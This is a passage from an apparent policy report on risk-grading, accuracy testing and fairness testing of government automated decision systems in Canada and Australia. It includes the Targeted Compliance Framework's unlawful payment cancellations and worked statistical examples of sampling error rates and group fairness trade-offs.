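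Business rules are easier to check than a machine-learning system, which is one defence of the narrower policy. This is a reason to check the two kinds of system differently, but a poor reason to leave one of them ungraded, because losing a pension harms a person just as much when the faulty rule is easy to read.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that federal departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It also covers older systems if a department significantly modifies them. The directive applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including rules-based systems, even when an official makes the final decision. It does not cover some institutions, notably the Canada Revenue Agency, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive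 on Automated Decision-Making*.

Departments grade a system with an online questionnaire, which they complete at the start of design and again before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, explains the scoring. There are 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
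| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards, such as audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of those points (62 or more) may take 15 per cent off its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I is up to 25 per cent, Level II is 26 to 50, Level III is 51 to 75, and Level IV is 76 to 100.

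A system with 96 risk points, or 57 per cent, is in Level III. If the department scores well on safeguards, a 15 per cent discount reduces the total to 81.6 points, or 48 per cent, and the system moves down to Level II. The discount can move any system with a raw score between 51 and about 59 per cent from Level III to Level II.

Adding up points also lets low scores in one area offset high scores in another. A system with the maximum scores for impact and type of decision, but zero elsewhere, would have 60 points. That is 36 per cent of the total, or Level II, despite the worst possible answers about how it could affect people. A real system is unlikely to score zero on data and technology, but it would need about 26 points from the other areas to reach Level III. Under the Australian method, one high rating is enough for a high overall grade, but this means a system with one serious risk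 gets the same grade as a system with eight.

Australian officers who are unsure should choose the higher rating, while Canadian departments that do not know an answer should select the option with the lowest score. The Canadian instruction is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a protection it cannot confirm, but it is a mistake for questions about risk, because the less a department knows about its system, the safer the system looks.

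### What each level triggers

The table gives the main requirements from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Canada has since amended the directive, so some details may be out of date. On the May 2026 page, the requirements for peer review and human involvement still increase with the impact level.

| Level | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
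|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | None | The system may decide | None |
| II: moderate impact | At least one expert | The system may decide | None |
| III: high impact | At least one expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV: very high impact | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Staff training increases from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV. At every level, departments must publish the final assessment before using the system, consult their lawyers from the concept stage, prepare tests for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

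The requirements become much more demanding at Level III. From that level up, a person must make every final decision, and the department's most senior official must approve the system. A department whose draft score is 52 per cent, just inside Level III, therefore has an obvious incentive to revisit its answers to lower the score.

The directive also has a gap, because it leaves out programs that only automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria from legislation. The guide's example is a program that limits eligibility to people aged 18 or over. This exemption avoids paperwork for trivial software, but it relies on the program applying the law correctly. The faulty age test described earlier, which refused everyone under 19, would probably look exempt to the department that built it.

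Robodebt is a harder case. The Canadian directive would probably have covered it, because the program replaced a judgement about whether the evidence proved a debt. But an official could have called it an automated calculation, since it divided annual income by 26. An official who believed that averaging was a valid way to work out income would not have seen any judgement to replace.

### How well Canadian departments comply

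There is little public evidence on compliance. An outsider would need both the published assessments and a list of every system the directive covers to work out a compliance rate. During the directive's third review, stakeholders asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat for a public register of automated systems, stronger oversight, assessments that were better and easier to find, and a study of whether the existing requirements worked. These requests suggest that publication had not yet made departments' work easy to check, though they do not show how many departments broke the rules.

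The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's own proposals point to similar problems. Its draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have required peer reviewers to examine the impact assessment as well as the system. Departments would also have had to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the result, and use these records to correct problems. A questionnaire completed before launch cannot supply this information because the system is not yet in use.

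### Three systems side by side

Chaney gives three examples of automated decision-making with very different risks. The first is a rules-based program that calculates and pays a rebate from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after a visit to the doctor. The second, also rules-based, advises an official that a visa application is invalid because details are missing. The third is an AI tool that calculates how much support a person should receive from the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). The grades below are unofficial judgements based on the five questions.

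| | Medicare rebate | Incomplete visa application | Disability support budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person could lose | Usually a modest sum | Time, a fee or a chance to apply | Daily care and independence |
| People affected | Most of the population | Many applicants | Everyone whose budget the tool sets |
| Can the agency undo it? | Yes, with a later payment | Often, unless a deadline has passed | Only partly, because back-payment cannot replace missed care |
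| Judgement involved | Very little | Little for a blank field, more for an inadequate answer | A great deal |
| Person between output and outcome | None | An official who receives the advice | None, if staff cannot change the result |
| Suggested grade | Low | Low to medium | High |

Graders could reasonably disagree about how much the rebate's scale matters. One might call the system low-risk because each error is small and easy to fix, while another might want more than a light check because there are so many payments. Both could accept having no official review individual rebates, provided the agency tests every change to the formula and compares total payments with what it expected. The grade should determine how much checking the system gets, and for this program most of that checking should be of the system as a whole rather than of individual rebates.

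The visa program's risk grade depends on what happens after it flags an application, so two offices using identical software could receive different grades. If an official writes to the applicant and asks for the missing page, a false alarm delays the application by a few days. If the official rejects the application, the applicant may learn of the problem only after an existing visa has expired.

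Under Canada's scope guide, a program that advises an official that an application is invalid would also fall only partly within the directive. The directive covers recommending approval or denial to an officer, but not clerical work such as checking that all mandatory fields are filled in. A cautious grader would treat the advice as a recommendation, especially if officials rarely question it.

Few people would rate the disability tool as low-risk, but they could disagree about how much protection the human assessor provides. In the process Chaney describes, as in aged care, a person does the assessment and the program determines the support. The assessor only supplies the inputs and cannot correct a budget that makes no sense for the person being assessed. So although a grader might count this as human involvement, the case for a high risk grade seems much stronger. A tool that only proposed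 a budget, and left officials free to change it after properly reviewing the case, might deserve a medium grade.

The grade measures how much damage an error would do, and therefore how hard the agency should look for errors. Supporters of such a tool could argue that human planners are inconsistent and that a program may treat people more equally. If so, that is a reason to build the tool, but it doesn't lower the grade.

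Existing Australian rules do not reflect these differences well. The federal AI policy does not cover the rebate and visa programs because they are rules-based. It would cover the disability tool only if the tool used AI, and Chaney notes that the real tools may rely on fixed rules. Even an AI version might be exempt, because the agency that runs the NDIS is a corporate Commonwealth entity, and the policy encourages but does not require such entities to comply. In Canada, a department that used a tool to generate a score or classification for a client would have to complete the questionnaire whatever technology the tool used.

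### Whether agencies can grade themselves

Both countries let the agency that wants a system decide how risky it is. That agency may have promised savings or a launch date, and a low risk grade means less work. In Australia, the assessing officer can be a project officer from the business area that will use the system. Officials can reach a low grade without lying if they describe the system narrowly, assume that staff will read every recommendation, or take the supplier's word about the data.

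It still makes sense to start with self-assessment because the project team knows the system best, and an outsider would have to ask it most of the same questions. Answering them during design also lets the team change a bad plan while that is still easy. Self-assessment becomes a problem when nobody else checks the answers.

One remedy is to publish the assessment so that outsiders can challenge wrong answers. If a department states that its decisions are easy to reverse, a welfare lawyer whose clients are still waiting for a reversal can contradict it. Canada requires departments to publish the final assessment, whereas the Australian policy requires only that they keep the assessment up to date and list the rating in an internal register. But publication works only if people can find the document and know enough about the system to spot a wrong answer. The Canadian stakeholders' requests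 suggest that people could not always do both.

Outside review goes deeper because the reviewer can examine the system itself. It is mandatory for Canadian systems at Levels II, III and IV, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Review is not compulsory at Level I, so a department that wrongly scores a system at 24 per cent avoids the reviewer who might have caught the mistake. Reviewers also may not be independent, since the eligible experts include officials from other government bodies and contractors whom the department pays.

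Someone outside the agency could close that gap with little work by re-grading a random sample of the systems with low scores. The sample could be small. If one low grade in ten were wrong, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one wrong grade. Agencies would also know that any low score might be checked. In Australia the Digital Transformation Agency could draw such a sample from the registers it receives every six months, but it would find almost no rules-based systems in them.

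## Testing whether decisions are accurate

An accurate decision matches the outcome the law requires on the facts of the case. Agencies often measure something easier, such as how often the program agrees with officials' past decisions or whether it follows its own business rules. A program can score close to 100 per cent on both measures and still make wrong decisions. If officials wrongly refused one claim in ten, a machine-learning system that copied them perfectly would do the same. Robodebt followed its business rules but still raised debts that people did not owe.

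Accuracy is harder to define when a decision involves discretion, because two careful officials can lawfully reach different results on the same facts. A checker then has to assess whether the decision-maker considered the person's circumstances and chose an outcome the law allowed.

### Writing cases with known answers

The main official guidance on testing is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide*. A working group of agencies first published it in 2007, and the Ombudsman updated it in March 2025 with the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department. The guide sets no sample size or maximum error rate for testing, so each agency has to choose its own.

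The guide recommends "known outcome" testing. Staff write imaginary cases, use the Act to work out the right answer to each, and check whether the program gives the same answers. The policy owner, the part of the agency responsible for the rules, should lead this work, since programmers may not notice that a specification misreads the Act.

A good set of test cases includes ordinary cases, rare ones and cases just on either side of a legal boundary. The income test described earlier has a free area of A$150 a fortnight, so testers would try earnings of A$149, A$150 and A$151. Rare cases might include a claimant with three employers, or a claim for a period when the payment rate changed. The Ombudsman advises agencies to keep old versions of their business rules available for any backdated decisions they have to make, and testers should check that the program uses the right version.

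Ideally two experts would answer each case separately, without seeing the program's result, and a third would settle any disagreement. If the experts still cannot agree, the law may be unclear, and the agency needs legal advice before it programs either reading. The guide also suggests asking outside organisations for scenarios that test the system's limits. A welfare lawyer, for example, is likely to think of cases that nobody on the project team has considered.

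The Attorney-General's Department warns that automation can de-skill human decision-makers. This would also make testing harder, because an agency that loses its experienced assessors will struggle to write the correct answers for the next round of tests.

Such a test set has a much higher proportion of hard cases than real life does, so a program that fails 10 per cent of the test cases may make very few mistakes in practice. Even a program that passes them all may still fail in a situation nobody imagined.

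### Running the program beside officials

Before launch, an agency can have both the program and officials decide the same real applications, with only the officials' decisions taking effect. This shows how the program handles messy, incomplete information. It also lets the agency compare the program's accuracy directly with the officials', provided it does not assume the officials are always right.

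Suppose the program and the officials each decide the same 2,000 applications, and they disagree on 120. An expert panel examines all 120 and finds the program wrong in 50 and the officials wrong in 70. The panel also examines a random 200 of the 1,880 cases on which the program and the officials agreed, and finds both wrong in four. At that rate, both were wrong in about 38 of the 1,880.

| | Applications | Program wrong | Officials wrong |
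|---|---|---|---|
| They disagreed | 120 | 50 | 70 |
| They agreed | 1,880 | About 38 | About 38 |
| Total | 2,000 | About 88 (4.4%) | About 108 (5.4%) |

An agency would have estimated the program's error rate at 6 per cent, the share of cases in dispute, if it had treated the officials as correct, and at 2.5 per cent if it had examined only the disputes. The program looks slightly more accurate than the officials, but if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100.

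### Sampling live decisions

After launch, the agency should regularly draw a random sample of real decisions and have experts decide each case again. The experts need an audit trail for this, a record of the data, the rules and each step that led to the result. The Ombudsman's guide recommends that the system generate this record automatically and that users be unable to alter it.

Suppose experts check 400 decisions and find 20 errors, a rate of 5 per cent. Another random sample of 400 would probably give a slightly different number. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

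√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

A range of about two standard errors either side of the estimated error rate runs from roughly 3 to 7 per cent. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to low rates, gives 3.3 to 7.6 per cent, or about 3 to 8. If the agency makes 500,000 decisions a year, its best estimate is 25,000 wrong outcomes, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 15,000 to 40,000. Halving the width of the range would take about four times as many checks.

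Even if the experts found no errors in 400 decisions, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.75 per cent, or 3,750 wrong outcomes a year.

These calculations assume that the sample is random and the experts are right. They also provide little information about uncommon kinds of decision. If one kind makes up 0.2 per cent of the total, a random sample of 400 has about a 45 per cent chance of containing none. The remedy is to sample each important kind separately, with extra checks on those that can do the most harm, and then weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

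The technology industry body AIIA (2025) proposed that agencies report their error rates and decision volumes every year. This would be useful if the reports also explained how the agency chose the sample of decisions to check, who checked them and what counted as an error.

### Counting wrongful refusals and wrongful grants

A single error rate may not show who is affected by the mistakes. In the table below, two programs each decide 400 claims, granting 320 and refusing 80, and each makes 20 errors.

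| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 16 | 4 |
| Wrongful grants | 4 | 16 |
| Overall error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 20% | 5% |
| Share of grants that are wrong | 1.25% | 5% |

At 500,000 decisions a year, Program A would wrongly refuse about 20,000 people and Program B about 5,000. Program A would probably save money, so a finance team that looked only at overpayments might well prefer it. Wrongful grants also do harm, because they cost public money and can leave recipients with a debt, but someone wrongly refused may have nothing to live on until the error is corrected.

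The agency also needs to sample enough refusals and enough grants. If 16 of 80 sampled refusals are wrong, the estimated error rate is 20 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 30 per cent. Checking 400 refusals and 400 grants would measure accuracy much better than checking 400 decisions chosen without regard to outcome.

### Why complaints undercount errors

Complaints are a poor substitute for sampling. People who receive too much money have little reason to complain and may not know about the mistake. People who are wrongly refused may assume that the computer was right, or may be too ill or busy to argue. If one in twenty of Program A's 20,000 wrongly refused claimants complained, the agency would receive 1,000 justified complaints and might conclude that only 0.2 per cent of its decisions were wrong.

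An agency may not know how many people object to decisions. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which oversees services for jobseekers, could not tell the Ombudsman how many of its contracted employment providers' decisions jobseekers had challenged between July 2022 and July 2024. It also had no reliable record of the outcomes of complaints about providers, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). DEWR began recording those outcomes in March 2025.

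Complaints are worth reading closely because a cluster of similar ones can show a checker where to look, but they cannot provide an error rate.

### Retesting after every change

The Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to test a system whenever they modify it and to monitor its decisions for as long as they use it. A small correction can cause errors elsewhere in the system, so testers should rerun all the test cases, not only those the correction concerns. They should do the same when the system starts using new data, because another agency may define "income" or "spouse" differently from the Act.

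A change in the law is easier to miss than a change to the code. Rerunning the old test cases will not reveal the problem, because their expected answers are based on the old law and the program will still pass. Someone first has to read the amendment, work out which expected answers have changed and update them.

### "Must" becomes "may"

DEWR's Targeted Compliance Framework is the best-documented recent example of a federal system that did not keep up with the law. Since July 2018 it has governed what happens when jobseekers on income support miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job searches. DEWR is responsible for the policy, contracted providers record most missed tasks, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on penalties. A largely automated computer system connects their work.

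A jobseeker who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. Anyone it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone". There, a person loses one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. For the third, the system cancelled the payment, and the person had to wait four weeks and apply again.

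Until 8 April 2022, the law said that the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. The wording then changed to "may", so an official had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. For instance, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might have no good excuse and still not deserve to lose a month's income.

The computer system stayed the same. It cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and the official never considered the new question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) found these cancellations unlawful. There were 985, affecting 964 people, before DEWR paused them on 4 July 2024.

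The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) asked for the new law but failed to apply it. Its policy staff thought the amendment would only support existing practice. They assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021, Services Australia questioned the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting that month, DEWR repeated that it intended no change in process, and the Ombudsman found no record of Services Australia pursuing the issue further.

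### Why the quality checks passed

DEWR tested whether its software followed the business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that these tests compared the software with the law. Services Australia's checking system looked for decisions the legislation did not support. The Ombudsman thought it was unlikely to catch the cancellations because the agency believed the law supported them.

A larger random sample would not have solved this. There were about 110 of these cancellations a quarter. The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, counted nearly 350,000 payment suspensions for jobseekers in the first quarter of 2025. If suspensions were about as common in the earlier years, a random sample of 400 compliance actions would have had roughly a 12 per cent chance of including at least one of the cancellations. A reviewer who found one would probably have marked it correct, because everyone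 involved was working from the old rule.

One test case could have exposed the fault before the amendment took effect. It would describe a jobseeker who had no reasonable excuse but whose circumstances made cancellation too harsh. The right answer would be "an official must decide", which the program had no way to produce. The case would have had to come from someone who had read the new section without being told that it changed nothing. The guide advises that the policy owner should lead the testing, but that advice has a weakness, because here it was the policy owner who mistakenly believed the section changed nothing.

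### Finding the fault and stopping it

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR about something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice on it. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. If cancellations ran at a steady pace, roughly 350 of the 985 happened after the lawyers raised the issue. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped at the first warning, but thought DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft advice. DEWR did not brief the Ombudsman until late November 2024.

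An agency that finds a possible fault has to weigh the consequences of pausing the system against those of continuing to use it. In this case, a pause would have let some people keep payments that an official might lawfully have cancelled, while continuing meant taking a month's income from people already below the poverty line. The agency should decide before launch who can suspend a system and on what evidence. The Ombudsman's guide advises planning for large-scale errors before a system goes into use.

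The missing discretion was only one of the system's faults. DEWR also found five programming errors:

- Two errors kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long. Together they affected 1,165 jobseekers, and IT staff identified the first of them in April 2020.
- The repair of those two caused a third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.
- A fourth, present since 2018, put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them.
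- The fifth concerned people whose payments DEWR had suspended and who had four weeks to "reconnect" with employment services. The system counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, which cost people two days.

The third error is a good reason to rerun every test after a repair. A boundary case should catch the fifth. If DEWR notifies a jobseeker of a failure on 1 March and of the need to reconnect on 3 March, the four weeks end on 31 March, but the faulty program would count to 29 March. A test case in which the person reconnects on 30 March would reveal the error.

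The fifth error may also have affected the most people. According to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the system generally applied these cancellations too early from December 2020. The Ombudsman's second report cites an analysis in The Guardian that put the number of people with unlawful cancellations above 300,000. The report treats this as a concern about other jobseekers and does not confirm the figure, so 964 is not a reliable total for the people harmed by the framework's faults.

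### Outside reviews and repairs

DEWR commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to compare the computer system with the policy and business rules. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Deloitte concluded in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of the system's decisions. Years of changes had made the system increasingly unstable, and its logic did not match the policy or the law. A separate legal review examined how officials were making decisions.

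The Ombudsman's second report, in December 2025, dealt with fairness and compensation. DEWR had decided to compensate only people whose payments an official would have left in place under the new law. The Ombudsman called this approach unfair, partly because people had to find evidence about events up to three years earlier. By the start of December, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445. On DEWR's own assessment, all 985 decisions were unlawful, but only about two-thirds of the people should have had a different outcome. That share is a rough estimate, because nobody can know what an official would have decided at the time.

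The government then set aside A$44 million to fix known problems in the framework, most of it for human decision-makers (The Point, 2026). In August 2026 DEWR's head, Duggan, made successful system testing a condition of restarting any paused decisions (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). According to DEWR, cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work resumed on 26 October 2026. DEWR expects the other paused decisions, including the cancellations that the 2022 amendment affected, to resume in early 2027. In October 2026 it began inviting other people with potentially incorrect cancellations to claim compensation.

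The 2022 Act also required DEWR's head to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for jobseekers who use digital services, but it is still unfinished more than four years later. DEWR prepared a draft, then put it off after the Robodebt royal commission so that it would be consistent with the Attorney-General's Department's work on automated decisions, which led to the July 2026 announcement. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have made the safeguards and revised them later if necessary. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026. Other agencies could make the same mistake if they postpone their own checks until the government's framework arrives.

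### How often people get it wrong

Human decisions are a reasonable benchmark for a computer program, but agencies seldom measure how accurate those decisions are. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, warned that high staff turnover, limited training and work pressure made errors more likely under complicated laws, but the warning did not include an error rate.

Some figures are available for the Targeted Compliance Framework because government staff reviewed many of the providers' decisions. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 reports that someone in the Penalty Zone had failed to meet a requirement. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that it rejected 27 per cent of them after talking to the jobseeker. In a separate desk review over roughly the same period, DEWR removed between 17 and 19 per cent of the failures that providers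 had recorded at different stages.

These rates are high, but they are not exactly error rates, because some providers may have decided reasonably on what they knew. Of the reports Services Australia rejected from July 2022, 21 per cent involved a medical condition, and another 21 per cent involved people who had misunderstood the requirement or confused it with a similar one. In another 7 per cent there had been no failure, for example because nobody had properly notified the person. An agency therefore has to decide whether to judge decisions against the information on file or against the true facts. Reviewers who only reread the file will miss many decisions that were wrong on the true facts.

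The figures do not show that a program would have done better. A program given only the fact that someone had missed an appointment would have made the same mistake. The 27 per cent also can't be fairly compared with the unlawful cancellations, because it is a rejection rate after interviews, while the cancellations resulted from a single legal fault that affected every case. A fair comparison would need the same cases and the same expert panel, as in the parallel run described above.

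Human errors also feed into automated decisions. A test that assumes the demerits are correct would count a penalty as correct even if it was based on a wrong demerit. If each of five demerits independently had an 18 per cent chance of being wrong, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one was wrong. Real mistakes are not independent, and later reviews remove some of them.

### What machine learning and language models add

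The compliance framework's faults were in written rules, so once the lawyers had identified the missing discretion, DEWR could list every cancellation under the relevant section. When a machine-learning system makes an error, no single rule produced it, and experts may have to re-examine a large sample of decisions, or all of them, to find the other people affected. A language model, a machine-learning system that generates text, can give a reason for its answer, but that reason may not describe how the model produced the answer.

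A model can agree with the past decisions it was trained on and still be inaccurate, because those decisions may have been wrong. A model trained on the framework's cancellations from 2022 to 2024 would have learned that people without a reasonable excuse lose their payments. It could have matched those records perfectly while repeating the unlawful practice, and correcting the written policy would not have changed the model.

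A model can also become less accurate over time as jobs, family arrangements and the wording of applications change, making new cases less like the training data. If an agency buys a language model as a service, the supplier may also replace the underlying model. The agency should treat that as a code change and retest, so its contract must require the supplier to give notice.

Small samples are bad at detecting changes in the error rate. Suppose an agency checks 400 decisions each quarter and the true error rate rises from 5 to 7 per cent. If the agency makes 500,000 decisions a year, the rise adds 10,000 errors a year, but the difference between the samples taken before and after it could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, the agency would need to check about 2,200 decisions each quarter. Between quarterly checks, it can monitor signals that are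 easier to track, such as the refusal rate, and order a larger check when one changes suddenly.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets a borderline claim right in 80 per cent of runs. A tester who ran it once would probably record a pass, but two people with identical claims would receive different outcomes 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The overall error rate can hide this, because across many borderline cases the number of mistakes stays about the same even though they affect different people each time. Testers should run each case several times and record both how often the answer is right and how often it changes, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Settings that reduce randomness help, though they do not always remove the variation.

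## Testing whether decisions are fair to different groups

A system with a low overall error rate can still be wrong far more often about some groups than others. Suppose a fifth of an agency's claimants come from overseas, and its program gets 9 per cent of their claims wrong but only 4 per cent of everyone else's. The overall error rate of 5 per cent hides the gap, so the agency has to sort the results by group to find it. It also has to decide what counts as equal treatment, which is harder because there are several reasonable definitions and a system usually cannot meet all of them.

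### Fair procedure and fair results

In its July 2026 announcement, the government promised fair decisions but did not define "fair". In administrative law, fairness is mainly about procedure. Before an official makes a decision that harms someone's interests, that person should usually learn the case against them and have a chance to answer it. The official must also be impartial and appear so. The Attorney-General's Department lists procedural fairness and impartiality among the principles that agencies must consider when they design an automated process.

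Discrimination lawyers and computer scientists usually call a system fair if it treats groups alike, such as men and women, or young and old people. This is different from fair procedure, and a system can have one without the other. A program that sent out debt notices and allowed no reply would break the rules of fair procedure even if it treated every group identically. An agency might also give everyone it investigates a careful hearing, but only after a program had picked twice as many innocent migrants as innocent locals to investigate.

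Counsel, a magazine for barristers in England and Wales, distinguishes two kinds of possible challenge to automated benefit decisions. An agency that cannot explain a decision may face a procedural challenge, and a biased decision may lead to a discrimination claim. A lawyer can check much of the procedure by reviewing the agency's process and a sample of files, but checking how decisions treat different groups also requires statistics.

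### What Australian discrimination law covers

Four federal Acts contain most of the relevant law, and they apply to agencies that administer federal programs.

| Act | Main attributes it protects |
|---|---|
| Racial Discrimination Act 1975 | Race, colour, descent, national or ethnic origin |
| Sex Discrimination Act 1984 | Sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, intersex status, marital or relationship status, pregnancy, breastfeeding |
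| Disability Discrimination Act 1992 | Disability |
| Age Discrimination Act 2004 | Age |

Some exemptions apply. The age pension can have a qualifying age, for example, because Parliament set one.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, as a program would if it raised people's risk scores for being over 60. Indirect discrimination means imposing the same requirement on everyone when it disadvantages people with a protected attribute and is not reasonable in the circumstances. A program can discriminate indirectly without using the attribute or having any data on it.

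A program that refuses every claim with a gap in the claimant's address history over the past five years would refuse many recent refugees, even if it held no information about race. The legal argument would then be about whether requiring a complete five-year history is reasonable. An agency that needs only to confirm where someone lives now would struggle to defend asking for five years of addresses.

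This law is harder to apply to a machine-learning system. The Sex and Age Discrimination Acts cover a "condition, requirement or practice" and require the agency to prove that it is reasonable. Using risk scores to choose whom to investigate could well be a practice. But the indirect discrimination provision in the Racial Discrimination Act covers a "term, condition or requirement" that a person does not or cannot comply with, and a risk score is not something a person can comply with. It seems unsettled how an Australian court would deal with this.

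People affected by a biased system will find it hard to prove the bias, because each sees only their own result. The Attorney-General's Department warns that these people may be unable to identify the source of the bias if the agency does not explain how it made the decision. The agency has everyone's results, so it is the obvious body to test for bias.

### How to run a group test

The agency chooses the groups, finds out who belongs to each, compares the results, looks for the cause of any difference and decides what to do about it.

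The protected attributes are a sensible starting point for choosing groups. The agency should add any others that its rules might affect, such as casual workers in the case of an income test, and settle the list before it sees any results. With 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, it would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" gap by luck alone. Small groups need separate samples, as rare kinds of decision do. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up nearly 4 per cent of Australia's population, so a random sample of 400 decisions might include only about 15 that concern them.

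The next step, finding out which groups people belong to, is often the hardest. An agency that pays benefits knows its clients' ages but may not know their ethnicity or whether they have a disability. It can ask them to volunteer the information, or obtain it from another agency if the law allows. Either way, it should keep this data away from the program that makes the decisions.

An agency can also estimate which group a person belongs to, for example from their name or postcode, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a program flags 20 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another of the same size, and the agency guesses correctly for 80 per cent of each group. The measured rates would be 18 and 12 per cent, so a gap of 10 percentage points would look like 6.

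To compare error rates, the agency needs experts' answers for people the system did not flag as well as those it did. Otherwise the agency cannot tell how many cases the system missed in each group.

If there is a gap between groups, the cause could be a faulty rule, poorer data about one group, biased past decisions in the training data or a real difference in circumstances. In a rules-based system, staff can trace the affected cases to a particular rule. With a machine-learning system, they can remove one input at a time, retrain it and see whether the gap narrows. Robodebt's formula did not use age, but it created false debts for people with uneven earnings, including students, so a comparison by age would probably have shown a gap. Tracing the cause would have led the department to income averaging, which was unlawful for everyone.

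The agency can then correct the rule, improve the data, change the score that triggers a flag or drop the system. It might also keep the system unchanged if there is a good reason for the gap, but it should record that reason. After any change, the agency should test all the groups again, because a fix for one group can harm another.

### Why one system can be both fair and unfair

Suppose a system looks for overpayments in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 200 people received too much, and in group B, 100 did. In both groups the system catches 80 per cent of the overpayments and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else.

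| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an overpayment | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong flags (false positives) | 80 | 90 |
| Share of the whole group flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Share of correctly paid people wrongly flagged | 10% (80 of 800) | 10% (90 of 900) |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% (160 of 240) | 47% (80 of 170) |

A correctly paid person has the same 10 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged in either group, so the system is fair by that measure. But more than half the flags in group B are wrong, compared with a third in group A, so members of B could object that a flag is much weaker evidence against them than against members of A. Members of A could also object, because the system flags them more often.

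The reason is in the formula for the odds that a flag is right:

odds = (catch rate ÷ wrong-flag rate) × (people with an overpayment ÷ people without one)

For group A, the odds that a flag is right are (0.8 ÷ 0.1) × (200 ÷ 800) = 2, or two right flags for every wrong one. For group B, they are (0.8 ÷ 0.1) × (100 ÷ 900) = 0.89. The first bracket describes the system and is the same for both groups. The odds differ only because overpayment is more common in group A, as the second bracket shows, and the system does not control that.

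The agency could make flags in group B as reliable as those in group A by requiring stronger evidence before flagging someone in B. To do this while still catching 80 per cent of B's overpayments, it would have to cut wrong flags in B from 90 to 40, or 4.4 per cent of the group's correctly paid people. A correctly paid person in A would then be more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in B. Alternatively, the agency could keep the wrong-flag rate at 10 per cent in both groups and catch only about 36 per cent of the overpayments in A. Flags would then be right 47 per cent of the time in both groups, but overpaid people in A would be far more likely to be missed than those in B.

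When underlying rates differ between groups, a system that wrongly flags some cases cannot have the same catch rate, wrong-flag rate and reliability of flags for every group. More accurate software can narrow the gaps but will not close them all unless it makes no wrong flags.

A framework that requires only "fair" results would let each agency choose whichever measure of fairness its system passes. The framework should specify the measure, which may depend on what happens when a system flags someone. If a flag starts an intrusive investigation, there is a strong case for giving innocent people in every group the same risk of being investigated. If officials treat a flag almost as proof, its reliability matters more. For a program that refuses claims, a better measure might be the share of eligible people in each group whom it refuses.

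The underlying rates may be misleading if investigators checked one group more than another. Suppose 15 per cent of people in each group had an overpayment, but investigators checked 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. The agency's records would show overpayments for 9 per cent of A and 4.5 per cent of B, and a model trained on those records could rate people in A as twice as risky. Checking a random sample from each group would expose the mistake.

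### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

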